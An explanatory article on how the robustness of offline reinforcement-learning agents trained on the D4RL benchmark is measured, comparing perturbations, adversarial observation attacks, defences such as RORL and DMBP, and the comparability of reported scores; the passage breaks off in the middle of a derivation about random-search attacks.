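# Measuring the Robustness of Offline Reinforcement-Learning Agents on D4RL: Perturbations, Metrics and Comparability

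## What is D4RL, and what does robustness mean for an agent trained on it?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making agent from a fixed set of recorded experience, with no further trial and error in the environment. Older papers call it batch reinforcement learning. It is useful because collecting fresh data can be expensive or risky, while logs from earlier operation often exist already (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021, *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*). D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning) is a public collection of such logs, together with the simulators in which researchers test the trained agents. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *D4RL*, and Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) still call it the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning in *Minari*. An agent trained on D4RL is robust to the extent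 that it keeps performing when something disturbs its sensors, its motors, the physics of its world or the data it learned from.

### The Hopper task

One D4RL task, the Hopper, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The Hopper is a simulated one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, and its job is to hop forward. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation of the current version, gives the details. At every step the agent receives eleven numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. These make up the state, or, seen from the agent's side, the observation. The agent replies with an action, which here consists of three torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. The simulator then advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a reward:

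reward = 1 for being upright + forward speed in metres per second − 0.001 × the sum of the squared torques

An episode lasts at most 1000 steps, or eight simulated seconds. It ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians, about eleven degrees. The return is the sum of all rewards in the episode. Since the torque penalty is at most 0.003 a step, the return depends almost entirely on staying up and moving fast. A fall forfeits the rewards from all remaining steps, so a disturbance that topples the robot at step 200 loses four fifths of a full episode's steps.

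The policy is the function that maps an observation to an action. The Q-function, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Nobody knows this function exactly, so a neural network called the critic estimates it. During training, a discount factor γ below 1 usually makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. The D4RL software documentation prescribes the undiscounted sum of rewards for the final score.

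### Why offline agents stay close to their data

Each record in a dataset holds a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. A typical algorithm trains the critic by moving Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the current policy would take in the next state. The reward and the next state come from the data. The action π(s′) does not, and the dataset may contain nothing like it, in which case the critic's value for it is an extrapolation. Some extrapolations come out too high and some too low, but training then pushes the policy towards whichever actions have the highest values, and so it selects the errors on the high side. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the outcome as policies that exploit value which does not exist. An online agent would try the overrated action,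 collect a poor reward and correct the estimate. An offline agent has no such chance, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the underlying mismatch between the learned policy and the policy that collected the data "distributional shift", and treats it as the key challenge of the field.

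The effect is large even on a task as small as Hopper. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained a standard online algorithm, DDPG, on three sets of Hopper data without letting it act. The first set came from an agent that had explored for a million steps with heavy noise on its actions. The second was the replay buffer of an online DDPG agent, shared as it grew, so both agents learned from the same data but only the online one had collected it. The third held a million steps from a trained expert. On all three, the offline learner did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data. With the expert's data, it soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

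Most offline algorithms are therefore conservative. They keep the policy close to the recorded actions, or they lower the estimated value of actions missing from the data. The following algorithms appear often in the robustness literature.

- Behaviour cloning ignores rewards and trains the policy, by supervised learning, to copy the recorded actions.
- BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning), from the same paper by Fujimoto and colleagues, uses a generative model to propose actions that resemble the data and takes the one with the highest Q-value.
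- CQL (conservative Q-learning), from Kumar and colleagues, lowers the critic's values for the policy's own actions and raises them for recorded ones, so that the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value.
- TD3+BC, from Fujimoto and Gu, adds a cloning term to the online algorithm TD3: the policy maximises λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where a is the recorded action and λ sets the balance.
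- IQL (implicit Q-learning) never evaluates an unrecorded action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) relies on expectile regression, a lopsided least-squares fit that gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data.
- SAC-N trains N critics and uses the lowest of their estimates; EDAC adds a term that keeps the critics diverse, so that fewer of them suffice.
- RORL, from Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, starts from the SAC-N target and also trains the policy and the critics to change little when the observation shifts slightly.
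- Decision Transformer has no critic. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, a sequence model predicts each action from earlier states and actions and from the return still to be earned.

There are reasons to expect cautious training to make an agent less robust. Kumar and colleagues note that the critic is trained only on states in the dataset, while the finished policy may meet others. A disturbance can easily push the agent into such states. Yang and colleagues found that the critic of a CQL agent on Walker2d, a two-legged D4RL robot, was not smooth, so a small shift in the observation could change the estimated value a great deal. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) add that a policy that must stay close to its data can learn to cope with a faulty joint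 only if the data include examples of this, which ordinary datasets do not.

Offline agents can be fragile even when nothing disturbs them. Fujimoto and Gu compared the worst of ten test episodes with the average of the ten and found wide gaps for every offline algorithm they examined, while agents trained online with TD3 typically varied little. An average score may therefore conceal some poor episodes. They suspected, but did not test, that the offline policies generalise badly to states they have not seen.

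### The datasets and the score

Most robustness studies use the walking tasks that Fu and colleagues label Gym-MuJoCo, after the software that runs them. The three robots are the Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah, and each has several datasets of differing quality. The table describes the five commonly used dataset types and gives normalized Hopper scores from *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which combines its own runs with published figures.

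| Dataset | Where the records come from | Behaviour cloning | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 3.7 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| medium | a policy whose online training stopped early | 54.1 | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| medium-replay | everything the medium policy experienced while it was learning | 16.6 | 60.9 | 94.7 |
| medium-expert | half expert records, half records from a weaker policy | 53.9 | 98.0 | 91.5 |
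| expert | a fully trained policy | 107.7 | 107.8 | 109.4 |

The medium dataset holds a million steps and the medium-expert dataset two million. Medium-replay is more varied but was far smaller in the original release, with 200,920 steps for the Hopper and about 101,000 for each of the other robots. Algorithms differ in how well they use this variety. Cloning the mixture of good and bad behaviour scores 16.6, while IQL, which takes outcomes into account, scores 94.7 on the same type of data. A robustness figure for "Hopper" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which dataset the agent learned from, and which version, since a later release corrected a fault in the Hopper data. Besides the walking robots, D4RL includes mazes (Maze2D and AntMaze), a dexterous robot hand (Adroit), a kitchen (FrankaKitchen), traffic control (Flow) and car driving (CARLA).

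Raw returns differ widely between robots, so Fu and colleagues put them on a common scale:

normalized score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 is the average return over 100 episodes of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. On the walking tasks, a score of 100 is the return of an agent trained online with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) lists the reference returns that are still in use, and the last column is calculated from them.

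| Robot | Random return (score 0) | Expert return (score 100) | Raw return per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −20.27 | 3234.3 | 32.5 |
| HalfCheetah | −280.18 | 12135.0 | 124.2 |
| Walker2d | 1.63 | 4592.3 | 45.9 |

In the original benchmark runs, for example, BCQ earned a raw return of 1752.4 on the Hopper's medium dataset. Adding 20.27, dividing by 3254.57 and multiplying by 100 gives a normalized score of 54.5. All datasets for the same robot share the same reference returns, so an agent trained on random data is scored on the same scale as one trained on expert data. An offline agent can score above 100 by beating the reference expert, as several in the table do.

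The same score can reflect different behavior. A Hopper that stood still for all 1000 steps would collect about 1000 in reward and score 31, so a disturbed agent that scores 31 may be standing still, or it may be hopping briskly and falling early. The return needed to score 100 also depends on which expert is used as the reference. Younis and colleagues rebuilt many D4RL tasks on maintained software and, separately, published new walking datasets. These datasets use the same formula but stronger experts, whose returns are 1.34 times D4RL's reference on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. Younis and colleagues warn against comparing scores on them directly with D4RL's.

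### Where a disturbance can enter

D4RL tests agents without disturbances, in the same kind of simulator that produced the data and with working sensors and motors. Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment among the properties that their benchmark does not explore in depth. Anyone who studies robustness on D4RL therefore has to add a disturbance and choose its form and strength. The benchmark gives these studies a common starting point and scale, but not a shared test of robustness.

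A disturbance of the observation leaves the robot where it is and gives the policy a false reading ŝ in place of the true state s. To keep the falsehood small, studies commonly confine ŝ to an l-infinity ball around s, as Yang and colleagues do:

B(s, ε) = all ŝ for which |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i

The perturbation size ε limits each coordinate separately, so the perturbation "ball" is shaped like a box. On the Hopper, the box has eleven dimensions, and all eleven readings can be off by ε at once. The perturbed state is then √11ε, or about 3.3ε, from the true state in straight-line distance.

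When an action is disturbed, the policy receives correct observations, but the motors execute a different command from the one it issued. Ayabe and colleagues replace each torque a with a + δa, where δ is between −ε and ε. A command of 0.5 with δ = −0.2 becomes 0.4, while a command of zero stays zero for any δ. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) describes robustness to action disturbances as less explored than robustness to false observations.

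A change of physics alters the robot or its surroundings, so a correct command has a different effect than it did in the data. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) changes the robot's kinematics (how it can move) and its morphology (the shape of its body), each at easy, medium and hard levels.

The last place a perturbation can enter is the training data, where the experimenter alters some of the records before learning begins. In the main experiments of *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), the corruption rate (the share of records altered) is 30 per cent. The corruption scale sets how far each altered value may move. For observations, the limit is this scale multiplied by the coordinate's standard deviation across the dataset.

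These kinds overlap, and papers label them differently, so the equation that defines a perturbation is a safer guide than its label. Ayabe and colleagues count a wrong friction coefficient as an action disturbance, which others would call a change in physics. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* uses the dynamics label for an attack that searches a small neighbourhood of the next state for the point with the lowest Q-value, although this closely resembles an attack on observations.

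A more basic distinction is when the disturbance occurs. Test-time robustness is how well an agent trained on clean data performs when it is disturbed after training, as in most work on observations, actions and physics. Training-time robustness is how well an agent trained on corrupted data performs in a clean environment. One does not guarantee the other. Ayabe and colleagues cite earlier work in which IQL withstood corrupted data better than other offline methods, yet IQL was among the algorithms that proved vulnerable in their own tests with disturbed motors.

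### Clean score, perturbed score and retained share

The clean score is measured with no disturbance in the training data or test environment, and the perturbed score is measured under a stated disturbance. If the disturbance is applied at test time, both scores can come from the same trained agent. Corrupted data require a new training run, so the scores come from two agents trained with the same algorithm, and some of the difference may be due to random variation between runs.

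The retained share is the perturbed score divided by the clean score. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* reports that its method DROCO lost 37.9 per cent of its performance under the strongest version of the lowest-Q attack just described, with a perturbation scale of 0.2, while two rivals, OTDF and IGDF, lost 73.6 and 84.0 per cent. The retained shares are therefore 62.1 per cent for DROCO, 26.4 per cent for OTDF and 16.0 per cent for IGDF.

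The retained share depends on the scale, because a normalized score of 0 is not a return of 0. The robot-learning project robomimic lists a clean score of 47.9 for TD3+BC on HalfCheetah's medium dataset, from a raw return of 5664. If a disturbance cut the score to 10, a raw return of about 961, the agent would retain 21 per cent of its normalized score but only 17 per cent of its raw return. The retained share also doesn't show how well the agent performs in absolute terms. An agent that drops from 100 to 60 keeps a smaller share than one that drops from 20 to 18 (60 per cent against 90), but it still scores higher.

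## How are an agent's observations perturbed, and how much do scores fall?

Researchers perturb the observations of D4RL agents with either random noise or errors chosen to harm performance. Scores fall by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 90% of the unperturbed score, depending on the perturbation, the robot, the training data and the algorithm.

### The state-adversarial decision process

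*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studied online agents and provides the formal model behind most of these tests. The model adds an adversary to the ordinary decision process, a function ν that replaces the true state s with a false reading ν(s). The agent takes the action π(ν(s)), but the environment's next state still depends on s. For example, if a Hopper leans forward by 0.05 radians and its sensor reads zero, the policy picks torques suited to an upright torso, and the simulator applies them to a leaning one.

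The false reading must lie in a set B(s), which in the experiments is the l-infinity ball of size ε. The theory also assumes that the adversary chooses the false reading from the current state alone, using a rule that never changes. This assumption covers attacks computed from a frozen policy, but not a sensor whose error drifts from day to day.

For a fixed policy there is a worst possible adversary. Under it, the value V(s) of each state satisfies

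V(s) = the minimum, over all ŝ in B(s), of the expected r + γV(s′) when the agent takes action π(ŝ) in state s

An agent's worst-case score at a given ε is therefore well defined, even if solving this equation exactly is impractical for a robot with continuous states. Finding the best policy under such an adversary is harder. In a three-state example, Zhang and colleagues let the adversary alter the observations so that the normally optimal policy always picks a wrong action and earns nothing, while a policy that acts at random still collects some reward. They also prove that in some problems no single policy is best in every state.

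Their most influential result for D4RL is a bound on the damage:

largest loss of value ≤ α × largest total variation distance between π(s) and π(ŝ)

The total variation distance runs from 0, when the policy gives actions the same probabilities at both readings, to 1, when the two sets of likely actions do not overlap. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. The bound suggests training policies whose actions change little within the ball, and attacking them by changing their actions as much as possible, although the largest change is not necessarily the most harmful. The bound is a weak guarantee, however. With the usual γ of 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward, while no two values can differ by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.01.

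### Five disturbances

Studies on D4RL mostly use the following disturbances, some of them under several names.

| Disturbance | False reading ŝ | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | s + u, with each uᵢ drawn evenly from −ε to ε | nothing |
| Gaussian noise | s + εz, with each zᵢ from a standard normal distribution | nothing |
| Action-difference attack | the ŝ in B(s, ε) that maximises the distance between π(ŝ) and π(s) | the policy |
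| Minimum-Q attack | the ŝ in B(s, ε) that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)) | the policy and its critic |
| Robust critic attack | the ŝ in B(s, ε) that minimises Q_R(s, π(ŝ)), where Q_R is a newly trained critic | the policy and some time in the test environment |

Gaussian noise perturbs observations more than uniform noise with the same ε, so the two are not interchangeable. Uniform noise changes each reading by at most ε, while Gaussian noise has no limit and 1.7 times the standard deviation. On the Hopper, only about 1.5 per cent of Gaussian draws keep all eleven readings within ε.

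For the action-difference attack, Zhang and colleagues measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the policy is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this reduces to a weighted squared distance between the average actions of the two distributions. Yang and colleagues use a symmetric version of the divergence in the RORL study.

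The minimum-Q attack also uses a critic to choose the worst of the wrong actions. Suppose the policy would apply a torque of 0.5 at the true state, and readings within the ball could move it anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. If the critic rates 0.3 lowest at the true state, the attacker supplies a reading that produces 0.3. The critic must evaluate the action at the true state s, as in Q(s, π(ŝ)), because the robot acts from s even when it observes the false state ŝ. Zhang and colleagues corrected an earlier attack that used Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which favours readings of states that the critic rates poorly, whether or not the resulting action does any harm. The next-state attack in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* still uses the older form, and the minimum-Q formula printed in *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) also has the false state as its first argument.

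A minimum-Q attack is only as good as its critic. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a new one for the attacker, and Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Policy*, brought the idea to D4RL as the robust critic attack. The attacker first watches the finished agent for 10,000 steps in the test environment, equal to ten full episodes, and then trains Q_R to minimise

(r + γQ_R(s′, a′) − Q_R(s, a))² + λ × the maximum, over all â near a, of (Q_R(s, â) − Q_R(s, a))²

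The first term fits the critic to the rewards that this policy earns. The second keeps the critic's output from changing abruptly when the action changes slightly, so that its slope gives the attacker a usable direction. On an online Walker2d agent with a clean return of 4619.5, Zhang and colleagues' action-difference attack at ε = 0.05 reduced the return to 4469.1, while the attack with the new critic reduced it to 913.7.

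All three attacks require a search through the ball, but the amount of searching differs between studies. Yang and Xu keep the worst of 20 random readings. Nguyen and colleagues take five gradient steps. Yang and colleagues report two versions. One keeps the worst of 50 random readings, and the other takes ten gradient steps from each of 20 starting points.

### How far scores fall

Nguyen and colleagues compared three standard algorithms on Walker2d at ε = 0.05. They trained each algorithm with five seeds on the expert, medium-expert and medium-replay datasets and took the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the runs). The table gives the clean score and the fall under each perturbation.

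| Algorithm | Clean score | Gaussian noise | Action-difference | Minimum-Q | Robust critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 73.5 | −1% | −5% | −41% | −34% |
| CQL | 55.8 | −2% | −23% | −34% | −75% |
| BCQ | 49.8 | −2% | −16% | −66% | −68% |

Noise of this size hardly matters on Walker2d, but adversarially chosen errors of the same nominal size can remove most of the score. The ranking of the algorithms depends on the attack. CQL holds up best against the minimum-Q attack and worst against the robust critic, plausibly because CQL deliberately distorts its critic's values during training, which makes attacks that rely on that critic less effective. Tests that used only CQL's own critic would have made it look about as robust as TD3+BC.

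Nguyen and colleagues then tested TD3+BC on all three robots. The combined score fell from 87 to 71 under Gaussian noise, 53 under the action-difference attack, 37 under the minimum-Q attack and 32 under the robust critic attack. Gaussian noise lowered the score by 18 per cent, compared with 1 per cent earlier, and almost all of the extra loss came from HalfCheetah. With expert data, noise reduced the HalfCheetah agent's score from 102.7 to 62.4, but the Hopper agent's only from 112.3 to 111.8. HalfCheetah agents trained on medium-replay data, which run much more slowly even without noise, lost almost nothing when it was added.

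The training dataset also affects how much an attack lowers the score. Averaged over the robots, the minimum-Q attack lowered TD3+BC's clean score by 40 per cent with expert data, 61 per cent with medium-expert data and 35 per cent with medium-replay data. The last figure is weak evidence of robustness, because the medium-replay agents scored poorly even without an attack. The Hopper agent scored only 32.0 on medium-replay data, against the 60.9 usually published for TD3+BC, perhaps because of an older dataset version or the short training of 500,000 steps.

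Yang and Xu found that noise had a much larger effect. Their TD3+BC agent for HalfCheetah, also trained on expert data, fell from 95.8 to 7.3 under Gaussian noise of 0.05. It retained 8 per cent of its score, while Nguyen and colleagues' agent retained 61 per cent under noise of the same nominal size. The units of the noise may explain much of this gap, since Yang and Xu add noise to the raw sensor values and many other studies rescale them first.

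The studies also differ on which attack is worse. Nguyen and colleagues found the minimum-Q attack more harmful than the action-difference attack for every algorithm, and Yang and colleagues found the same for RORL and EDAC on all three robots. But in Yang and Xu's tests of undefended agents, the action-difference attack did more harm in 28 of 30 comparisons. Their minimum-Q attack sometimes did less harm than uniform noise. On Hopper with medium-replay data, for example, CQL scored 66.3 under uniform noise of 0.10 and 84.6 under the minimum-Q attack. Picking the worst of 20 random readings should do more damage than taking the first, so the critic must have ranked the readings badly here. One cause could be that their formula uses the false state as its first argument.

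### Training agents to tolerate small errors

RORL is the reference point for defences on D4RL. Yang and colleagues start from SAC-N with ten critics and add three terms to its training:

- The policy smoothing term penalises the largest change in the policy's action distribution within a small ball around each recorded state.
- The critic smoothing term penalises the difference δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a) between a nearby state and the recorded one. The penalty is 0.8δ² if δ is positive and 0.2δ² if it is negative, so an overestimate costs four times as much as an equal underestimate.
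- The out-of-distribution term lowers the value of the policy's own actions at the nearby states. The reduction grows with the disagreement among the ten critics, measured by their standard deviation.

The last term counters a side effect of smoothing, which carries high values over from recorded states to neighbouring ones, where the data may not support them. Yang and colleagues leave this term out on HalfCheetah because the ten critics' value estimates are conservative enough there without it.

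The RORL paper reports tests on the medium-v2 datasets of the three robots, with four seeds, ten episodes per test and perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.3 on rescaled observations. For these tests, RORL was trained with perturbations of up to 0.07, much larger than the 0.001 to 0.01 used for its published clean benchmark scores. RORL was compared with SAC-10 (SAC-N with ten critics) and EDAC, which was also limited to ten critics, although the original EDAC uses up to 50 on Hopper tasks. The appendix gives a "robust score", the average normalized score over all the perturbation sizes tested.

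| Robot | Agent | Uniform noise | Action-difference, random search | Action-difference, gradient search | Minimum-Q, random search | Minimum-Q, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RORL | 58.6 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 43.5 | 28.2 |
| HalfCheetah | EDAC | 59.2 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC-10 | 60.1 | 45.6 | 34.2 | 39.8 | 25.7 |
| Walker2d | RORL | 94.1 | 91.0 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 43.3 |
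| Walker2d | EDAC | 95.1 | 68.3 | 37.2 | 62.1 | 35.9 |
| Walker2d | SAC-10 | 48.2 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 29.2 | 18.5 |
| Hopper | RORL | 84.8 | 78.4 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 34.7 |
| Hopper | EDAC | 72.2 | 69.7 | 45.5 | 38.3 | 23.7 |
| Hopper | SAC-10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

RORL leads under every deliberate attack. Its advantage over EDAC is large on Walker2d and Hopper and modest on HalfCheetah, where plain SAC-10 also does slightly better than EDAC. RORL has no advantage on HalfCheetah or Walker2d under uniform noise. SAC-10's Hopper results can't be used to judge its robustness, because it scores only 0.8 even in a clean environment and so has almost no room to fall.

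Yang and colleagues then removed the terms one at a time on Walker2d. The full method averaged 71.2 over the five disturbances. It averaged 68.7 without critic smoothing, 65.3 without policy smoothing, and 45.2 without the out-of-distribution term. Applying that last term only at recorded states gave 52.4. They conclude that the out-of-distribution term is the most important component.

Part of the out-of-distribution term's contribution, though, is that it makes the agent better even without an attack. Without the term, the score under harmless uniform noise drops from 94.1 to 68.4, and in a clean environment the agent scores little better than SAC-N. Dividing each attacked score by the uniform-noise score roughly corrects for this. Under the gradient version of the minimum-Q attack, the full method keeps 46 per cent of its uniform-noise score, the version without policy smoothing 42 per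 cent and the version without the out-of-distribution term 32 per cent. Under the gradient version of the action-difference attack, the figures are 60, 52 and 55 per cent, in the same order. These figures suggest that policy smoothing matters most against attacks on the action, and the out-of-distribution term against attacks guided by the critic.

Smoothing alone does not help other algorithms much. It slightly improved IQL on Walker2d and Hopper and had little effect on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, it helped EDAC a little at perturbation sizes from 0.2 to 0.3 but made the overall result worse.

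Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar result with TD3+BC. Their actor defence penalises (π(ŝ) − π(s))² when training the policy, and their critic defence penalises (Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a))² when training the critic. Averaged over attacks, robots and datasets, the actor defence raised the score from 0.53 to 0.57 and the critic defence raised it to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the expert's score. They describe these as gains of 11 and 10 per cent, but the correct figures are 7.5 and 3.8 per cent. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even the most favourable unrounded values would give only 9.5 and 5.7 per cent. They also tried five penalty weights and reported the best, which tends to overstate a defence's benefit.

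In the appendix results, the actor defence raised the average score across all robots and datasets from 40.2 to 46.7 under the minimum-Q attack and from 58.2 to 63.0 under the action-difference attack. Under the robust critic attack, the most damaging of the four overall, it made almost no difference (43.8 without the defence and 43.5 with it). On HalfCheetah with medium-expert data, it lowered the clean score from 91.9 to 66.9.

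Newer work on this kind of defence uses much the same tests. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (2026) trains agents with five seeds and adds Gaussian noise to their observations. In a separate test, it attacks them along the gradient of a loss. Its two augmentation methods improved scores at most of the noise levels tested.

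### Cleaning the observation first

Yang and Xu leave the policy unchanged and try to repair its input. Their method, DMBP, filters each observation through a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data in small steps. At each timestep, DMBP takes the noisy observation, the last action and its own estimates of the last four states. It produces 50 denoised estimates in parallel and passes their average to the policy. DMBP needs only the offline dataset, so the same model can serve any policy for that task.

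Errors can accumulate because each estimate becomes an input to the next. Yang and Xu therefore train the model on short sequences in which it must use its own earlier estimates. These sequences are six steps long for the Hopper. With a sequence length of one, which amounts to ordinary diffusion training, errors built up severely in their Hopper tests. The derivation also assumes that the agent knows its first state exactly.

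They tested five algorithms with and without DMBP, averaging scores over five checkpoints with 20 episodes each. The table shows the results for TD3+BC and RORL under Gaussian noise.

| Robot and dataset | Noise | TD3+BC clean | TD3+BC noisy | TD3+BC with DMBP | RORL clean | RORL noisy | RORL with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | 95.8 | 7.3 | 77.1 | 108.5 | 15.4 | 55.7 |
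| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.10 | 45.2 | 28.5 | 44.3 | 66.7 | 43.5 | 61.9 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 108.9 | 32.2 | 79.1 | 110.4 | 56.9 | 64.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.10 | 80.9 | 14.4 | 71.9 | 103.1 | 85.9 | 103.2 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.10 | 110.7 | 72.9 | 109.2 | 104.8 | 95.4 | 97.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.10 | 84.7 | 40.7 | 84.4 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.4 |

TD3+BC, which has no protection of its own, improves greatly, recovering nearly its full score in three of the six cases and most of it in the others. Recovery is weakest with expert data on HalfCheetah and Hopper, perhaps because experts rarely stray, so the model was trained on few examples of straying.

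RORL generally withstands noise better than TD3+BC, but it still collapses on HalfCheetah with expert data. Yang and colleagues published their stronger training perturbations only for the three medium datasets. If Yang and Xu used the published settings for expert data, their RORL agents trained against errors of only 0.005 in rescaled units.

DMBP also helps against most deliberate attacks. To make these tests fair, Yang and Xu let the attacker pass its 20 candidate readings through the denoiser and pick the one whose cleaned version does the most harm. Under the action-difference attack at 0.10, DMBP raised TD3+BC's score on Hopper with medium-replay data from 6.1 to 64.3, and RORL's from 51.6 to 97.5. But on Hopper with expert data, it lowered RORL's score under the minimum-Q attack from 79.8 to 59.4. A denoiser can add errors of its own, which may do more harm than those it removes if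 the policy was already coping with the attack.

### Missing sensors and lasting offsets

Real sensors also fail outright. Yang and Xu simulated this by setting one to five readings to zero from the second step of the episode onwards. They ran ten episodes for each possible single missing reading and, when several were missing, ten for each of 30 random combinations. DMBP keeps the known readings fixed and generates values for the missing ones that fit them, the way diffusion models restore a missing patch of an image. CQL and RORL performed much better with these reconstructions than without them, and with medium-replay data they performed almost as well as with full sensors.

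The test is particularly hard for the unaided agents because a reading of zero can describe a state that is missing from their training data. For example, a Hopper with a height of zero would be lying on the floor, but episodes end when its height falls below 0.7 metres, so the training data contain no such state.

Another common fault is a sensor that is wrong by the same amount for a long time. Random errors partly cancel from one step to the next, but a constant offset pushes the agent the same way at every step. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, study this case with a method called FORL. In episode j, the agent observes

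o = s + bʲ

where the offset bʲ stays fixed during the episode and changes between episodes. The offsets follow real-world time series instead of a noise formula.

An agent cannot separate the state from the offset using a single observation. Subtracting one observation from the next can help, because the offset cancels. If an agent in a maze moves north for three steps and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of some wall. FORL trains a diffusion model to turn such a history of movements and actions into a set of possible positions. A general forecasting model called Lag-Llama predicts the current offset from past ones. For each coordinate, FORL then chooses the forecast closest to one of the possible positions.

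The next table shows normalized scores averaged over five sets of time series. The basic policy is Diffusion Q-learning, an offline algorithm that uses a diffusion model to choose actions.

| Task | Policy alone | With forecast | With forecast and DMBP | With FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, medium | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
| Maze2D, large | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
| AntMaze, small (umaze-diverse) | 16.1 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 75.1 |
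| AntMaze, medium-diverse | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 48.7 |
| AntMaze, large-diverse | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 |
| Kitchen, complete | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |

DMBP adds little to the forecast here and sometimes makes it worse. It was designed to remove new noise using an accurate history, but a constant offset corrupts the history too. Training for robustness to small errors, as RORL does, does not help on its own either. On the large Maze2D task, RORL scored 2.8, TD3+BC 3.0 and Diffusion Q-learning 3.5. Combined with FORL, they scored 71.9, 34.4 and 38.8, respectively. RORL's lead with FORL could come from tolerating the remaining error better or from navigating better.

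To achieve its full results, FORL needs to be given the true past offsets at intervals, for example when a technician recalibrates a machine. Without any past offsets, its diffusion model alone scored about 2.5 times as high as the unaided policy. FORL also kept its advantage when the offset changed every 50 steps within an episode. A quarter of the usual offset was enough to make the other methods' scores drop suddenly.

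These drops in score are hard to compare with those on the walking robots, which Ada and colleagues did not test. In a maze, the agent observes its position, and an error in that position sends the agent into walls. The Hopper does not observe how far it has travelled, so a lasting offset would have to affect its height, angles or velocities.

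## How close do these attacks come to the true worst case?

An attacked score is only an upper bound on the worst-case score, the lowest expected return that false readings within the ball can cause. If an attack lowers a score from 90 to 60, the worst case is 60 or less, and a stronger attack might lower it to 20. A small drop can therefore mean either that the agent is robust or that the attack failed to find the most damaging readings.

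Running several attacks and keeping the lowest score tightens the bound, because the attack considered strongest is not always the most damaging. Nguyen and colleagues found their robust critic attack the strongest overall, but on medium-expert data their Hopper agent scored 54.2 under that attack and only 24.9 under the ordinary minimum-Q attack.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests online agents and reports the lowest score from six types of attack, including hundreds of separately configured attackers. Because each score is an average over only 50 episodes, the lowest tends to be slightly too low by chance, but this error is usually small compared with the differences between attacks.

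### How thoroughly the attacks search

At every step of an episode, the attacker must find a harmful reading in a box with 11 dimensions for Hopper, or 17 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The simplest method is to draw random readings and keep the worst. Yang and Xu do this, as do Yang and colleagues in the basic version of their attacks. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method with 50 draws.

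A simple model shows how little of the box such a search covers. Suppose that the harm from a false reading grows in proportion to the sum of the errors, with every sensor counting equally:

harm = w × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_d), where each error uᵢ lies between −ε and ε

1. The harm is greatest in the corner of the box where every error equals ε. It is then wdε.
2. In a uniform random draw, each error has a variance of ε²/3. The sum has a standard deviation of ε√(d/3), and the harm has one of wε√(d/3).
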